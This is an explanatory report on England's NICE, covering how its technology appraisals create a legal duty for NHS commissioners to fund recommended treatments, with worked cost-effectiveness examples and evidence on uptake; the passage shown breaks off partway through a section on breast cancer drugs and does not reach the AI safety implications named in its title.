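# NICE and the legal duty to fund what it recommends: evidence on uptake, and what it implies for AI safety

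## What is NICE and what kinds of guidance does it issue?

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is a public body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments are worth using and how to care for people with particular conditions. It bases its advice on evidence synthesis, which means finding, appraising and combining the studies on a question to reach an overall finding. Independent committees, whose members include clinicians, academics and patient representatives, turn the findings into recommendations. Some recommendations come from technology appraisals, which assess whether a particular treatment, usually a drug, is effective and worth its cost. If an appraisal recommends a treatment, the NHS has a legal duty to pay for it. NICE's clinical guidelines, which cover how to care for people with a condition, are advisory.

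### Why the government set it up

General taxation pays for nearly all NHS care, and patients pay little or nothing when they use it. Before NICE, local health authorities usually decided which drugs to fund. NICE's *25 years of helping to get the best care to people fast* describes the resulting worry that people in some areas could get treatments that others could not. Critics called this "postcode prescribing", and it is still called a "postcode lottery". The Labour government that took office in May 1997 promised to end it. The health minister John Denham blamed the problem on "the market approach to health care" and said that NICE's guidance would address regional variation, in an answer recorded in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament.

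Doctors also faced more research than anyone could read. *A Terrible Beauty* (Timmins, Rawlins and Appleby, 2016), a short history of NICE, quotes a professor of surgery who saw the index of medical research grow from two thin volumes in 1954 to 16 fat ones in 1984. Medical specialists and others responded by writing guidelines, but no central authority vouched for them and their quality varied hugely. By one claim, there were 167 for asthma. The government published its first plan for NICE in a policy paper of December 1997. *The Origins and Establishment of NICE*, the University of Liverpool's record of a seminar with people involved at the time, says the plan ran to about a paragraph and promised new guidelines, but didn't mention appraising medicines. Officials worked out how NICE would do that over the next two years.

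NICE opened on 1 April 1999 as the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, a type of NHS body called a special health authority. It has since changed its name twice but kept the acronym. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 re-established it from April 2013 as a non-departmental public body for England, which means it has its own board and works at arm's length from ministers. The health secretary still appoints the chair, and the health department still funds most of NICE's operating spending, about 70% in the year to March 2026 according to NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Fees for appraisals brought in another £13.8 million.

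### Licensing, appraising and paying

Three decisions, made by different bodies, determine whether NHS patients can get a new medicine. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses the drug if it judges it safe and effective enough to sell, regardless of price. NICE considers whether the benefit justifies the cost to the NHS, compared with the care that patients already get. Commissioners, the NHS bodies that decide which services to buy, then pay for the drug. Integrated care boards (ICBs), which replaced clinical commissioning groups (CCGs) in 2022, do most of the local buying. NHS England, the national body, buys many specialised services.

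The budget constraint falls on the commissioners. Smith and Chalkidou (2017), in *Should Countries Set an Explicit Health Benefits Package*, say that CCGs have fixed annual budgets and a statutory duty not to exceed them. A commissioner that funds an expensive new drug must therefore provide less of something else.

NICE's first case shows that a drug can be licensed without being good value. In October 1999 it advised doctors not to prescribe Relenza, an inhaled flu treatment from Glaxo Wellcome, then Britain's largest drug company. The drug appeared to shorten symptoms from six days to five. Only 70 of the 6,000 patients in the trial were elderly, so there was no good evidence that it prevented complications in the people whom flu is most likely to kill. NICE estimated that the drug, at £24 a course, would cost close to £100 million in an epidemic year, when the NHS was spending under £4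 billion a year on drugs outside hospitals. The company's chairman called the decision "ludicrous" and threatened to take the business out of the UK, but ministers backed NICE. A year later, with better evidence, NICE recommended limited use in high-risk patients.

At that time no law required anyone to follow NICE's recommendations, yet family doctors overwhelmingly followed this one. Timmins and colleagues report that pharmacists dispensed 212 prescriptions for Relenza between September 1999 and January 2000, when there might have been hundreds of thousands. The figure comes from Sir Michael Rawlins, who chaired NICE at the time and co-wrote the book. He also recalls that doctors were horrified at the thought of waiting rooms full of people with flu. The advice was easy to follow because it spared doctors work and saved the NHS money. A recommendation to start paying for something is much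 harder for a commissioner to follow, and the government later backed recommendations of that sort with a legal duty.

For most of NICE's history, it issued its decision on a drug months after the drug was licensed. In 2025–26 the median gap was 232 days. Since April 2026 the MHRA and NICE have offered companies a pathway in which they make the two decisions in parallel, and NICE expects this to bring medicines to patients three to six months sooner. The two bodies still apply separate tests, and passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

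### How NICE measures value

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) so that it can compare treatments as different as a cancer drug and an asthma inhaler. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent. Analysts score each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, then multiply the score by the time a patient spends in that state, so two years at a score of 0.5 make one QALY. To set the scores, researchers ask thousands of members of the public to judge how good or bad different states of health would be, then convert the answers into numbers (NICE, 2025).

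The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it gives, compared with current care:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care)

Suppose a new drug costs £15,000 more per patient than current care and gives the average patient half a QALY more. Its ICER is £15,000 ÷ 0.5, or £30,000 per QALY.

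NICE compares the result with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the cost per QALY up to which it normally judges a treatment good value. The threshold is a range, which the government raised to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in April 2026, and the imaginary drug would fall inside it. The committee also hears from patients, carers and clinical experts, and NICE can accept a higher price for treatments of the most severe diseases. Still, Smith and Chalkidou cite a statistical analysis of past appraisals in which cost-effectiveness had much more influence than any other factor the researchers could quantify.

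A threshold makes sense only because the budget is limited. In the textbook reasoning, which Smith and Chalkidou set out, the health service ranks every possible treatment by its cost per unit of health and funds the best value first until the money runs out. The threshold is the cost per unit of health of the last treatment funded. Funding anything above it would displace a treatment that produces more health for the same money. The health that the money would have produced elsewhere in the NHS is the opportunity cost. If an ICB gives the imaginary drug to 20 patients, it spends an extra £300,000 and gains 10 QALYs. If the same £300,000 would have bought 15 QALYs in other services, patients as a whole are 5 QALYs worse off, although the 20 who got the drug are better off and the people who lost out are hard to identify. In practice, nobody has ranked everything the NHS does. The current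 range is a government decision about how much to spend on new treatments, and how it compares with the true opportunity cost is an empirical question.

### How often NICE recommends a medicine

NICE usually says that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year. In the year to March 2026 it completed 98 evaluations of medicines, recommending 66 and rejecting 7. The other 25 ended without a decision because the company submitted no evidence or submitted evidence that did not meet NICE's specifications. NICE leaves these "terminated appraisals" out of the percentage, which makes the approval rate for the year 90%. Counting them would lower it to about two-thirds.

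The terminated appraisals affect how to interpret the 91%, because in many of them the company withdrew expecting NICE to reject the drug. NICE's *Medicines data* (2025), a paper for its board, reports interviews that NICE and the industry's trade association held with the ten companies that had recently terminated the most appraisals. For 70% of the drug uses discussed, the company had withdrawn mainly because it thought NICE would probably not find the drug clinically and cost effective. For the other 30%, the reasons were commercial, such as a market too small to repay the cost of an appraisal.

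In 2024–25, 43% of positive recommendations were "optimised", which normally means that NICE recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients than its licence allows. Counting optimised recommendations, rejections and missing submissions together, *A review of 25 years of National Institute of Health and Care Excellence decision making* concludes that most appraisals have limited patients' access in some way. This is compatible with the 91% figure, which counts a drug as approved even if only some of the patients covered by its licence can have it. NICE's *Technology appraisal data* lists 1,094 appraisals since March 2000, containing 1,443 recommendations, of which 85% were positive.

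### The kinds of guidance

NICE issues several kinds of guidance, though technology appraisals get most of the press attention. The first appraisal, in March 2000, was about the extraction of wisdom teeth. The first clinical guideline, on schizophrenia, followed in December 2002. The table lists the main kinds of guidance as of 2026.

| Kind of guidance | What it covers | Who acts on it | Does it bind? |
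|---|---|---|---|
| Technology appraisals | A particular treatment, usually a new drug | ICBs and NHS England; local authorities for public health services | Yes, if positive: they must fund it, normally within three months |
| Highly specialised technologies guidance | Treatments for very rare conditions, affecting fewer than 1 person in 50,000 | NHS England | Yes, if positive: it must fund it, normally within three months |
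| Clinical guidelines | Care for people with a condition, including diagnosis, treatment and long-term management | Clinicians, hospitals and commissioners | No |
| HealthTech guidance | Medical devices, diagnostic tests, digital tools and surgical or similar procedures | Clinicians, hospitals and commissioners | No |

*The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* regulations (2013) set the legal distinction between the rows. They give NICE a general power to offer advice and guidance, and deal separately with the two kinds of recommendation that NHS bodies must fund. NICE's *Introduction to health technology evaluation* makes the same distinction, describing NICE's guidelines and HealthTech guidance as coming "without mandated funding". The funding mandate is the legal duty to pay for a treatment recommended in a technology appraisal.

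NICE has a separate programme for very rare diseases because companies find it hard to run large trials, or to recover their costs, with so few patients. The programme uses a much higher threshold, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. Few drugs qualify for it. Of ten candidates that NICE's prioritisation board considered under revised criteria, one qualified and nine went to an ordinary technology appraisal.

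NICE's HealthTech guidance, which combines formerly separate programmes for diagnostics, procedures and medical technologies, has all been advisory. But in February 2026 NICE and its partners launched the National HealthTech Access Programme, which puts a few selected products through a full technology appraisal, with a funding mandate like the one for medicines. The first two topics are a capsule sponge test for early signs of oesophageal cancer and AI tools that help identify breast and prostate cancer. In the annual report, NICE's chairman, Sharmila Nebhrajani, says the mandate removes one of the biggest barriers to adoption.

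Most of NICE's recommendations are advisory. It has issued more than 27,000 since 1999, and by its own counts technology appraisals account for about one in twenty. In *NICE*, an academic history of the institute, Atkinson and Sheard suggest that the advisory guidelines arguably shape patients' experience of care even more than the appraisals do.

Rawlins (2015) writes in *National Institute for Clinical Excellence* that NICE's original remit was to appraise technologies and develop clinical guidelines, and that it had to consider both clinical and cost effectiveness in each. The two use similar but not identical methods, and NICE acknowledges in its annual report that differences in approach and evidence between its programmes sometimes prevent it from including an appraisal's recommendations in the guideline on the same condition. An appraisal also usually concerns the purchase of one product,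 while a guideline may recommend changes to how a whole clinic works. Despite these differences, NICE allows an unusual comparison. It uses similar methods of evidence synthesis to advise the same health service, but commissioners must fund some of its recommendations and are free to decline many more.

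## How does a technology appraisal become a legal duty to pay?

After a positive technology appraisal, commissioners have three months to start paying for the treatment. During the appraisal, the company that sells the treatment submits evidence, an academic group checks it, and an independent committee decides whether the NHS should use the treatment. NICE (2022) describes these steps in a manual that it last updated in March 2026. A new medicine normally goes through a single technology appraisal, which covers one drug for a particular use.

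### Choosing the topic and submitting the evidence

The health secretary must refer a technology before NICE can issue a binding recommendation on it, but NICE does much of the selection itself. It identifies medicines approaching a licence, asks companies when they will be ready, and schedules each appraisal around the expected licensing date. For devices and diagnostic tests, NICE's prioritisation board can choose a technology appraisal instead of advisory guidance, again subject to a minister's referral.

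NICE then drafts a scope, which defines the question the appraisal will answer, and consults stakeholders on it. These include the company, its competitors, patient charities, professional bodies, the health department, NHS England and local commissioners. Most of them are also "consultees", who can submit evidence, nominate experts and appeal against the result. Competitors are not consultees, so a company can comment on a rival's appraisal but cannot appeal if NICE recommends the rival's drug.

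The company supplies most of the evidence. It has 56 days from NICE's invitation to submit a systematic review of the clinical and economic studies, along with a working computer model of the drug's costs and benefits. The first evidence synthesis therefore comes from the party with the most to gain from a favourable recommendation. *Developing the guidance*, the process chapter of NICE's manual, includes some protection against selective reporting. The company's medical director must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the relevant trial data it holds worldwide. The company must also allow licensing authorities to share with NICE the data it submitted to them.

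Charities, professional bodies and commissioners can submit evidence by the same deadline. NICE asks them about current treatment, how the new treatment affects patients' lives, and practical matters such as staffing and training. If NICE terminates the appraisal because the company submits nothing, commissioners have no duty to pay for the drug and decide for themselves whether to buy it.

### The academic critique and the committee meeting

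NICE sends the submission to an external assessment group, an independent academic team that reviews the evidence and tests the company's model. NICE and the group have 21 days to send the company questions, and the company has 14 days to answer. The group can then rerun the model with different assumptions and report the results. The company checks the report for factual errors. If NICE thinks another round of comments would settle a disagreement before the committee meets, it gives stakeholders 28 days to respond to the report. In the less common multiple technology appraisal, which compares several treatments, the academic group reviews the literature itself instead of relying on one company's review.

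Suppose that a company's drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the care it replaces, and the company's model predicts that it adds 0.4 QALYs. Its ICER is £12,000 ÷ 0.4, or £30,000 per QALY. The academic group notices that the trial lasted two years, but the company assumed that the benefit continues for the rest of patients' lives. When the group changes only that assumption, so that the benefit fades after the trial, the gain falls to 0.3 QALYs and the ICER rises to £40,000 per QALY.

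The appraisal committee, which includes some members from the life sciences industry, usually meets online with the public watching. Clinical and patient experts help explain the evidence. Two company representatives answer questions and correct factual errors, but they leave before the committee agrees its recommendation in private. NICE staff stay but don't take part in the decision, which the committee normally makes by consensus.

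No ICER guarantees a recommendation or a rejection. Below £25,000 per QALY, NICE normally expects the committee to recommend a treatment unless the committee doubts the model or the evidence. Between £25,000 and £35,000, the committee must explain how it took account of uncertainty, health inequalities and any benefits missing from the QALY estimate. Above £35,000, the committee needs a stronger case as the ICER rises. An ICER of £30,000 is now in the middle of the range, but it was at the top of the £20,000 to £30,000 range that NICE used until April 2026.

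### What can change the decision

The committee is normally more cautious when the evidence is weaker. It also wants more certainty about treatments that will cost the NHS a lot in total, because a mistake about them does more damage. It can be more flexible about rare diseases, children and complex new technologies, where good trials are hard to run.

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) has analysed how committees settle these disagreements. In 2024–25, the ICER the committee used was closer to the academic group's estimate in 70% of topics, up from 55% the year before. ABPI represents drug companies and has an interest in showing that NICE is strict, but the figures suggest that the academic critique affects decisions.

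If the committee cannot tell whether the imaginary drug's benefit lasts, it may be able to postpone the decision. It can recommend a medicine with "managed access" if it could plausibly be cost effective at the price on offer and new data could settle the question within five years. Patients receive the drug while the company collects the data, and the NHS pays from a dedicated fund instead of its routine budgets. NICE then appraises the drug again, and if it decides against it, patients who have not started treatment cannot have it.

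The severity of the disease can also change the result. NICE measures severity by the future health that patients lose under current care:

Absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with current care

Proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the condition

Both shortfalls are measured against people of the same age and sex in the general population. The committee can multiply a drug's QALY gain by 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.85. It can multiply the gain by 1.7 if the absolute shortfall is at least 18 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.95. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies.

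Suppose people without the disease would expect another 15 QALYs, while patients on current care expect 2. The absolute shortfall is 13 and the proportional shortfall is about 0.87, so the weight is 1.2. The drug's 0.4 QALYs count as 0.48, and its ICER falls from £30,000 to £25,000. If patients expected only half a QALY on current care, the proportional shortfall would be about 0.97, the weight 1.7 and the ICER about £17,600. The ABPI found that 72% of the eligible topics it analysed received no severity weighting.

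A severity weight changes how much the committee values the health gain without making the gain any larger. To show the difference, NICE asks for each drug's net health benefit with and without the weight:

Net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

If the NHS could otherwise gain one QALY for every £25,000 it spends, the £12,000 spent on the drug would have produced 0.48 QALYs elsewhere. The drug produces 0.4, a net loss of 0.08 QALYs for each patient treated. A severity weight of 1.2 raises the drug's 0.4 QALYs to 0.48, so it breaks even. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 0.34 QALYs elsewhere, and the drug brings a net gain of about 0.06 even without the weight. NICE considers that there is an ethical case for valuing health gains more highly in severe disease, so it can recommend a drug that reduces the population's health overall if the committee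 has applied a severity weight.

The company can also improve the result by lowering its price. The committee has no power to set prices, but it can consider a discount that NHS England has approved. NICE expects companies to offer one in their first submission unless they want the drug judged at its list price. The discount is usually a simple percentage, which NHS England can agree to keep confidential. If the company takes 25% off its £16,000 price, the extra cost falls to £8,000 and the ICER to £20,000.

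Discounts on other companies' drugs can instead raise the new drug's ICER. If current care has a list price of £4,000 but the NHS pays £2,000, the new drug costs £14,000 more and its ICER is £35,000. The company selling the new drug may not see its competitor's discount, so it builds a model with a blank field for each rival price. The academic group fills in the true figures in a confidential appendix for the committee. NICE may then publish only whether the ICER was above or below an acceptable level, so neither the public nor the company can check the exact figure behind the decision.

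| Assumption about the imaginary drug | Extra cost | QALYs counted | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's original case | £12,000 | 0.40 | £30,000 |
| Benefit fades after the trial | £12,000 | 0.30 | £40,000 |
| Severity weight of 1.2 | £12,000 | 0.48 | £25,000 |
| Severity weight of 1.7 | £12,000 | 0.68 | About £17,600 |
| 25% discount on the new drug | £8,000 | 0.40 | £20,000 |
| Hidden discount on current care | £14,000 | 0.40 | £35,000 |
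| Benefit fades, weight of 1.2 and 25% discount | £8,000 | 0.36 | About £22,200 |

The estimate of 0.4 QALYs also depends on the scores that NICE gives to different states of health. In 2026 NICE was preparing to consult on a new set of scores, which could change both QALY estimates and ICERs.

### Consultation, final guidance and appeal

If the committee supports the drug in line with the company's submission and expert opinion, NICE normally skips the consultation and writes the final draft. NICE normally consults if the committee wants to reject the drug, ask for more research, recommend managed access, or restrict the drug more tightly than the company and experts proposed. Stakeholders then have 28 days to respond to the draft, and members of the public can comment. At this stage, NICE accepts new evidence only if it has requested the evidence or agreed in writing to consider it.

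These rules give people who want a drug more chances to object than they give those who would have to pay for it. A patient charity can respond to a draft rejection, but a commissioner that thinks a recommended drug is poor value usually has no draft to respond to. It can still submit evidence at the start and appeal at the end.

An initial rejection often leads to an argument about price. When the committee's preferred assumptions are clear, NICE sends them to the company, which has seven days to say whether it accepts them and will increase its discount. Draft guidance can also state the highest ICER the committee would accept, which lets the company work out the price it needs. Suppose the committee decides that the imaginary drug adds 0.3 QALYs and that it will accept £30,000 per QALY. The drug can then cost at most £9,000 more than current care, so the company must cut its price from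 £16,000 to £13,000, a discount of about 19%. If NICE considers the new offer low risk, the committee's chair can decide that it is good enough, and the committee can agree the final wording electronically instead of meeting again. NICE can also delay the draft for up to 42 days while the company negotiates a more complicated deal with NHS England.

NICE usually sends the final draft to stakeholders within 35 days of the committee meeting. Consultees then have 15 working days to appeal. If the recommendation is positive, they must give notice of an appeal within the first five. If nobody does, NICE publishes the guidance.

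NICE's *Making an appeal* allows a consultee to argue only that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence. Unfairness means a fault in the process, such as leaving out relevant data, so a consultee cannot win by arguing that it is unfair to deny patients a drug. A recommendation is unreasonable only if it is obviously wrong or illogical. The company selling the imaginary drug could appeal if the committee had ignored its data on long-term survival, but not merely because the committee found the data unconvincing.

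According to NICE, five people who did not help to develop the guidance hear the appeal. They consider only evidence that the committee had. They can send the guidance back to the committee or ask for changes, but they do not judge the drug themselves. NICE's *After the appeal* explains that a party who is still dissatisfied can then only apply to the High Court for judicial review, and must do so promptly and within three months.

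### What regulation 7 requires

The committee's recommendation becomes binding only when NICE publishes it as final guidance. Publication triggers the duties in regulation 7 of *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* regulations.

The regulation defines a technology appraisal recommendation as one that tells health bodies to provide funding within a specified period, so that patients can have the treatment. The period starts on the day of publication and ends three months later. NICE may not choose a shorter one. It must allow longer if it considers this appropriate and one of the permitted reasons applies:

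- the NHS cannot use the treatment properly until staff have had training
- the NHS does not yet have the necessary equipment, materials or facilities
- the NHS does not yet have other necessary resources, such as staff
- the treatment is not yet available in England.

Before allowing a longer period, NICE must consult interested parties, including the health secretary and NHS England.

The main duty is in paragraph 6 of the regulation: "A relevant health body must comply with a technology appraisal recommendation." The relevant bodies are NHS England, local commissioners (now ICBs) and, for public health services, local authorities. Each has the duty for the services it buys. The list does not include hospitals or individual doctors.

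Paragraph 8 requires each body to use as much of its existing funding as it needs to comply. It sets no upper limit and provides no new money, so a commissioner cannot refuse on the grounds that its budget is already allocated. To stay within that budget, it may have to spend less on services it has no specific duty to fund.

Ministers decide which technologies NICE appraises in this way, but paragraph 14 bans them from using that power to direct the substance of a recommendation. The health secretary can ask NICE to appraise the imaginary drug but can't order NICE to recommend it. *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes an amendment that lets ministers set the cost-effectiveness threshold but leaves the ban in place.

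The duty to pay applies only to treatments that NICE recommends. *Implementation*, a section of an older NICE appraisal, states that the NHS is not required to fund treatments that NICE does not recommend. Regulation 7 does not forbid commissioners from buying them. Recommendations for more research also create no duty to pay.

A second set of regulations, the *Standing rules*, covers how commissioners decide what to fund. They must have arrangements that ensure they comply with NICE's binding recommendations. For other treatments, they may have a general policy of not paying, but they must have a way to consider individual requests. If they refuse one, they must give the patient written reasons. They must also publish the reasons for their general policies or supply them to anyone who asks in writing.

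### When the duty began

The first funding duty took effect on 1 January 2002, almost three years after NICE opened. The governing Labour Party had promised in its election manifesto to make local health bodies fund the treatments NICE recommended. In November 2001 the health minister John Hutton told Parliament that the government was preparing to do so (Hansard, 2001), and on 14 December a health department bulletin informed NHS chief executives of the new rules. In July 2002 Hutton confirmed the starting date and said that NHS bodies had three months after NICE issued guidance to start funding "clinical decisions" within its recommendations (Hansard, 2002). Under this wording, the duty already depended on a clinician deciding to use the treatment.

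Hutton said in another answer that the duty also applied to recommendations issued before January 2002 (Hansard, 2001). Commissioners therefore became responsible for nearly two years of earlier appraisals at once. The government did not create a separate fund for them. His colleague Hazel Blears said that the money was already in the NHS's normal allocations, and that the purpose was to make access consistent across the country (Hansard, 2002).

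The duty first came from ministerial directions, which were instructions the health secretary could give to NHS bodies under the National Health Service Act 1977. Ministers could vary the directions using the same powers, and a senior civil servant could sign the changes on their behalf (Hansard, 2003). The government could therefore give the NHS more time to pay for a particular treatment. The 2013 regulations that replaced this system kept the three-month period but made NICE responsible for deciding whether to extend it.

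### What counts as compliance

A recommendation usually says that a treatment "can be used", or can be used "as an option". NICE explains that this choice is for the patient and clinician to make. The commissioner has to make the treatment available to them. A commissioner complies when a patient, after talking to a clinician, can choose the treatment without being prevented by local funding restrictions or by a local formulary, the list of medicines that doctors in an area are expected to use.

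If NICE recommended the imaginary drug, an ICB would have to make money available for it. The ICB could not cap the number of patients who receive it or insist that they try a cheaper drug first, unless NICE's own recommendation did so. Doctors would not have to prescribe it. They could decide that it was unsuitable for a particular patient or suggest something else, and the patient could refuse it. An ICB could comply fully even if its doctors never prescribed the drug, as long as the funding was in place and local rules did not discourage them from prescribing it.

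Patients have a matching right in the NHS Constitution, a government document that sets out what they can expect from the health service. They are entitled to treatments NICE has recommended if their doctor says these are clinically appropriate for them.

NICE suggests that commissioners publish their funding policies and contracts, and that hospitals publish their formularies. These documents can show that a drug is available. NICE suggests checking patients' notes and surveying patients to find out whether clinicians offer it. An organisation can therefore show that it has met its legal duty without collecting information about the drug's use.

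NICE gives commissioners 30 days instead of 90 for some medicines, but its descriptions of which ones differ. Its compliance page applies the shorter period to products from the Early Access to Medicines Scheme, which can supply promising drugs before they are licensed, and to products that went through a fast-track appraisal. NICE's *Implementation flowcharts* applies it to cancer medicines.

The fast track, introduced in 2017, was for treatments very likely to be good value, with an ICER of no more than £10,000 per QALY. In a paper for NICE's board, *NICE and NHS England consultation on changes to the arrangements for evaluating*, Longson (2017) described the 30-day period as a commitment from NHS England. Regulation 7 does not allow NICE to specify less than three months, so the shorter period seems to depend on that commitment rather than on the regulation. NICE's manual no longer lists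 a fast track among its processes.

### Delaying the duty when a treatment is expensive

A treatment can be good value for each patient and still be difficult to pay for if many people need it at once. If the imaginary drug costs an extra £12,000 a year per patient, treating 100 people costs an extra £1.2 million a year and treating 10,000 costs an extra £120 million. The ICER is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the number of patients, but a commissioner would have much more trouble finding £120 million within three months.

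NICE and NHS England introduced the budget impact test in April 2017 to deal with this problem. The test originally applied to treatments that would add more than £20 million a year to NHS spending in any of their first three financial years. Large drug companies argued that it was unnecessary because a rebate scheme already limited what the NHS spent on branded medicines. The ABPI suggested a threshold of £100 million. Some respondents feared that patients would wait longer for treatment, contrary to their right under the NHS Constitution.

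Longson replied that the NHS had already included the rebates in its budgets, and that a limit as high as £100 million would not give NHS England the control it needed. Some respondents had also misread the £20 million as the most the NHS would spend on a new treatment. NICE kept the figure but renamed the "budget impact threshold" the "budget impact test" to make clear that it was not a spending cap.

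The current trigger is £40 million a year. The 2024 agreement on medicine prices between the government and the industry included a commitment to consult on the increase, and NHS England's *Budget Impact Test threshold consultation* (2024) ran from July to September that year. The imaginary drug would exceed the trigger if more than about 3,300 patients a year received it at an extra cost of £12,000 each. With the 25% discount, it would take more than 5,000 patients.

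NICE estimates the budget impact early in the appraisal, and the company and NHS England can comment on its calculations. If the estimate is above £40 million, NHS England offers to negotiate with the company, and NICE can suspend the appraisal for up to 12 weeks to give them time. If no deal reduces the cost enough to avoid a delay, NHS England can ask for a funding variation, which gives the NHS longer than three months to comply. It also makes these requests for local commissioners, so an individual ICB does not negotiate its own extension.

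NHS England has to say how long a delay it wants and why. It must also explain how it will phase in the money, which patients will have access in the meantime, and how the delay will affect the rest. NICE's guidance executive decides, not the committee that appraised the drug. It considers whether NHS England has made a reasonable effort to reach a deal, whether the request is in proportion to the cost, and how serious the patients' condition is. If it provisionally agrees, it consults stakeholders for 21 days before making a final decision. The extension normally lasts up to three years, but NICE can allow longer in exceptional circumstances, as it did for the obesity drug tirzepatide.

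A high total cost can make a positive recommendation from NICE harder to obtain as well as slower to carry out. NHS England says the budget impact test has no influence on NICE's judgement of whether a drug is clinically and cost effective, but under NICE's manual, committees should seek more certainty about treatments with a large effect on NHS resources.

The legal basis for these delays is less clear than the procedure. NICE cites regulation 7, but the permitted reasons for delay do not explicitly include a high price or a large total cost. The closest is the lack of "other appropriate health services resources, including staff". That clearly covers a shortage of clinics and nurses, but it covers a shortage of money only if "resources" includes funding. The two shortages often occur together, since a treatment for a very large number of patients may need new services as well as a bigger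 drugs budget.

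## Do patients receive the treatments that the NHS must fund?

Many patients do, but uptake varies widely between treatments and between parts of England, and researchers have measured it thoroughly for only a few drugs. To measure uptake, they have to count both the prescriptions and the patients a recommendation was meant for, and counting those patients can mean reading medical notes or linking several databases. Low uptake does not prove that a commissioner has broken the law, because doctors and patients can still choose another treatment.

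### How the NHS responded to the first appraisals

The first national evaluation covered 12 appraisals that NICE published between March 2000 and June 2001, before the funding mandate took effect in January 2002. The mandate later also applied to earlier appraisals, but most of the national figures end at about the date it took effect, so the study mainly shows what the NHS did while NICE's recommendations were still advice.

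In *What's the evidence that NICE guidance has been implemented?*, Sheldon, Cullum and colleagues (2004) first analysed national statistics on prescriptions and operations as an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changed in level or slope after an event with a known date. Use of a new drug is often already rising when NICE recommends it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to NICE.

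Local audit staff then checked patients' notes for eight of the topics at a random sample of 20 acute hospital trusts, 17 mental health trusts and 21 primary care trusts (the local bodies then responsible for GP services). They returned 6,308 usable forms. The researchers also surveyed 120 senior managers and clinicians, of whom 68 replied, and interviewed staff at five of the hospital trusts.

| Subject of the appraisal | NICE's advice | What happened afterwards |
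|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth | Stop removing healthy ones | Extractions kept falling at the same rate as before |
| Artificial hips | Use types with a good ten-year record | Use of these types had been falling; the fall may have slowed slightly |
| Taxanes for breast and ovarian cancer (two appraisals) | Use at specified stages of treatment | Hospital use rose |
| Drugs for lung cancer | Consider several named drugs | No faster growth in the two drugs that were not taxanes |
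| Hearing aids | Offer the full range of analogue aids | The range did not widen |
| Implantable defibrillators | Consider routinely for certain patients | Use kept rising, with no visible change in the trend |
| Relenza for flu | Prescribe only to adults at risk, during outbreaks | Prescriptions stayed very low |
| Keyhole surgery for bowel cancer | Only within clinical trials | Stayed at about 0.1% of cases |
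| Keyhole surgery for hernias | Prefer open surgery for a first repair | Stayed at about 4% of first repairs |
| Drugs for Alzheimer's disease | Make available in mild and moderate disease | Use was already growing and did not speed up |
| Orlistat for obesity | Only for patients who have already lost some weight | Prescribing rose |

"No change" was sometimes a good result, because practice already matched NICE's advice. Surgeons did almost no keyhole operations for bowel cancer, and more than 90% of the wisdom tooth extractions in the audit met NICE's criteria. In both appraisals NICE advised the NHS to do less, so a duty to fund would have made no difference.

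Defibrillators and hearing aids are better examples of advice that the NHS did not carry out. An implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, cost about £20,000, and specialists with the right skills were scarce. The study had only a few years of quarterly figures, so its test could have missed a modest increase. Audiology departments welcomed the advice on hearing aids and immediately checked their services against it, but interviewees said they lacked the money to do more. The government was also piloting digital hearing aids, which undercut advice about analogue ones.

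Taxanes and orlistat showed the clearest increases. Interviewees said that NICE's recommendation had made it easier to get money for taxanes, even without a legal duty. Sheldon and colleagues suggest that marketing by drug companies might also explain why drugs did better than devices and surgery. They had no comparison group unexposed to NICE's advice, so they could not separate the effect of the advice from that of marketing.

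There were also signs that local differences, which NICE was created partly to reduce, were narrowing. The coefficient of variation between health authorities (the standard deviation divided by the average) fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in a year for orlistat, and from 1.1 to 0.97 for the Alzheimer's drugs.

### Whether the right patients got the treatment

The increase in orlistat prescribing did not necessarily mean that doctors were following NICE's recommendation. Of 689 records from GP practices, only 83 (12%) showed that the patient met the criteria on age, body mass index (BMI) and earlier weight loss. But 80% of the records lacked at least one piece of information, so some of the other patients may also have met the criteria. Of the 308 patients whose records had full details of earlier weight loss, 60% met that criterion. If those patients were typical, the true share meeting all three criteria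 was between 12% and 60%.

The breast cancer results look much better. Of 707 women who received a taxane, 706 received it appropriately. But the audit covered only women who had taken the drug, so it could not show how many others should have had it.

The ovarian cancer audit did include untreated patients. Only about a third of the 520 women had a record of receiving paclitaxel, the taxane NICE recommended. Oncologists told interviewers that NICE had overstated how well paclitaxel worked, and NICE later amended its guidance. Some of the low uptake may therefore have been a reasonable response to the evidence.

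Routine hospital statistics overstated how often the audited trusts followed NICE's preference for open surgery in first hernia repairs. The statistics suggested 96%, but when auditors read the notes of 545 patients, they found 65%. Sheldon and colleagues suspected that hospitals had miscoded many of the operations.

The trusts that complied more consistently tended to name a lead clinician as soon as NICE announced a topic, estimate the local cost early and audit their weakest areas. Staff there expected to have to comply, provided that someone found the money. One interviewee described the local policy on drugs as "no money no implementation". Another complained that every request for funding led to an argument about whether the money was already in the existing budget. When ministers introduced the funding mandate, they told Parliament that the money was already in existing budgets.

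### Breast cancer drugs under the funding mandate

In a later study, *Evidence into practice*, Gannon, Dodwell and colleagues (2023) examined the use of breast cancer drugs when the mandate had been in force for more than a decade. The study covered 168,449 women in England aged 50 and over who were diagnosed with invasive breast cancer between 2014 and 2019. The researchers linked the national cancer registry to a database of cancer drug treatment, so they could count both the women who were eligible for each drug and those who received it. They judged eligibility from the cancer's stage and receptors, the proteins that help determine which drugs will work.

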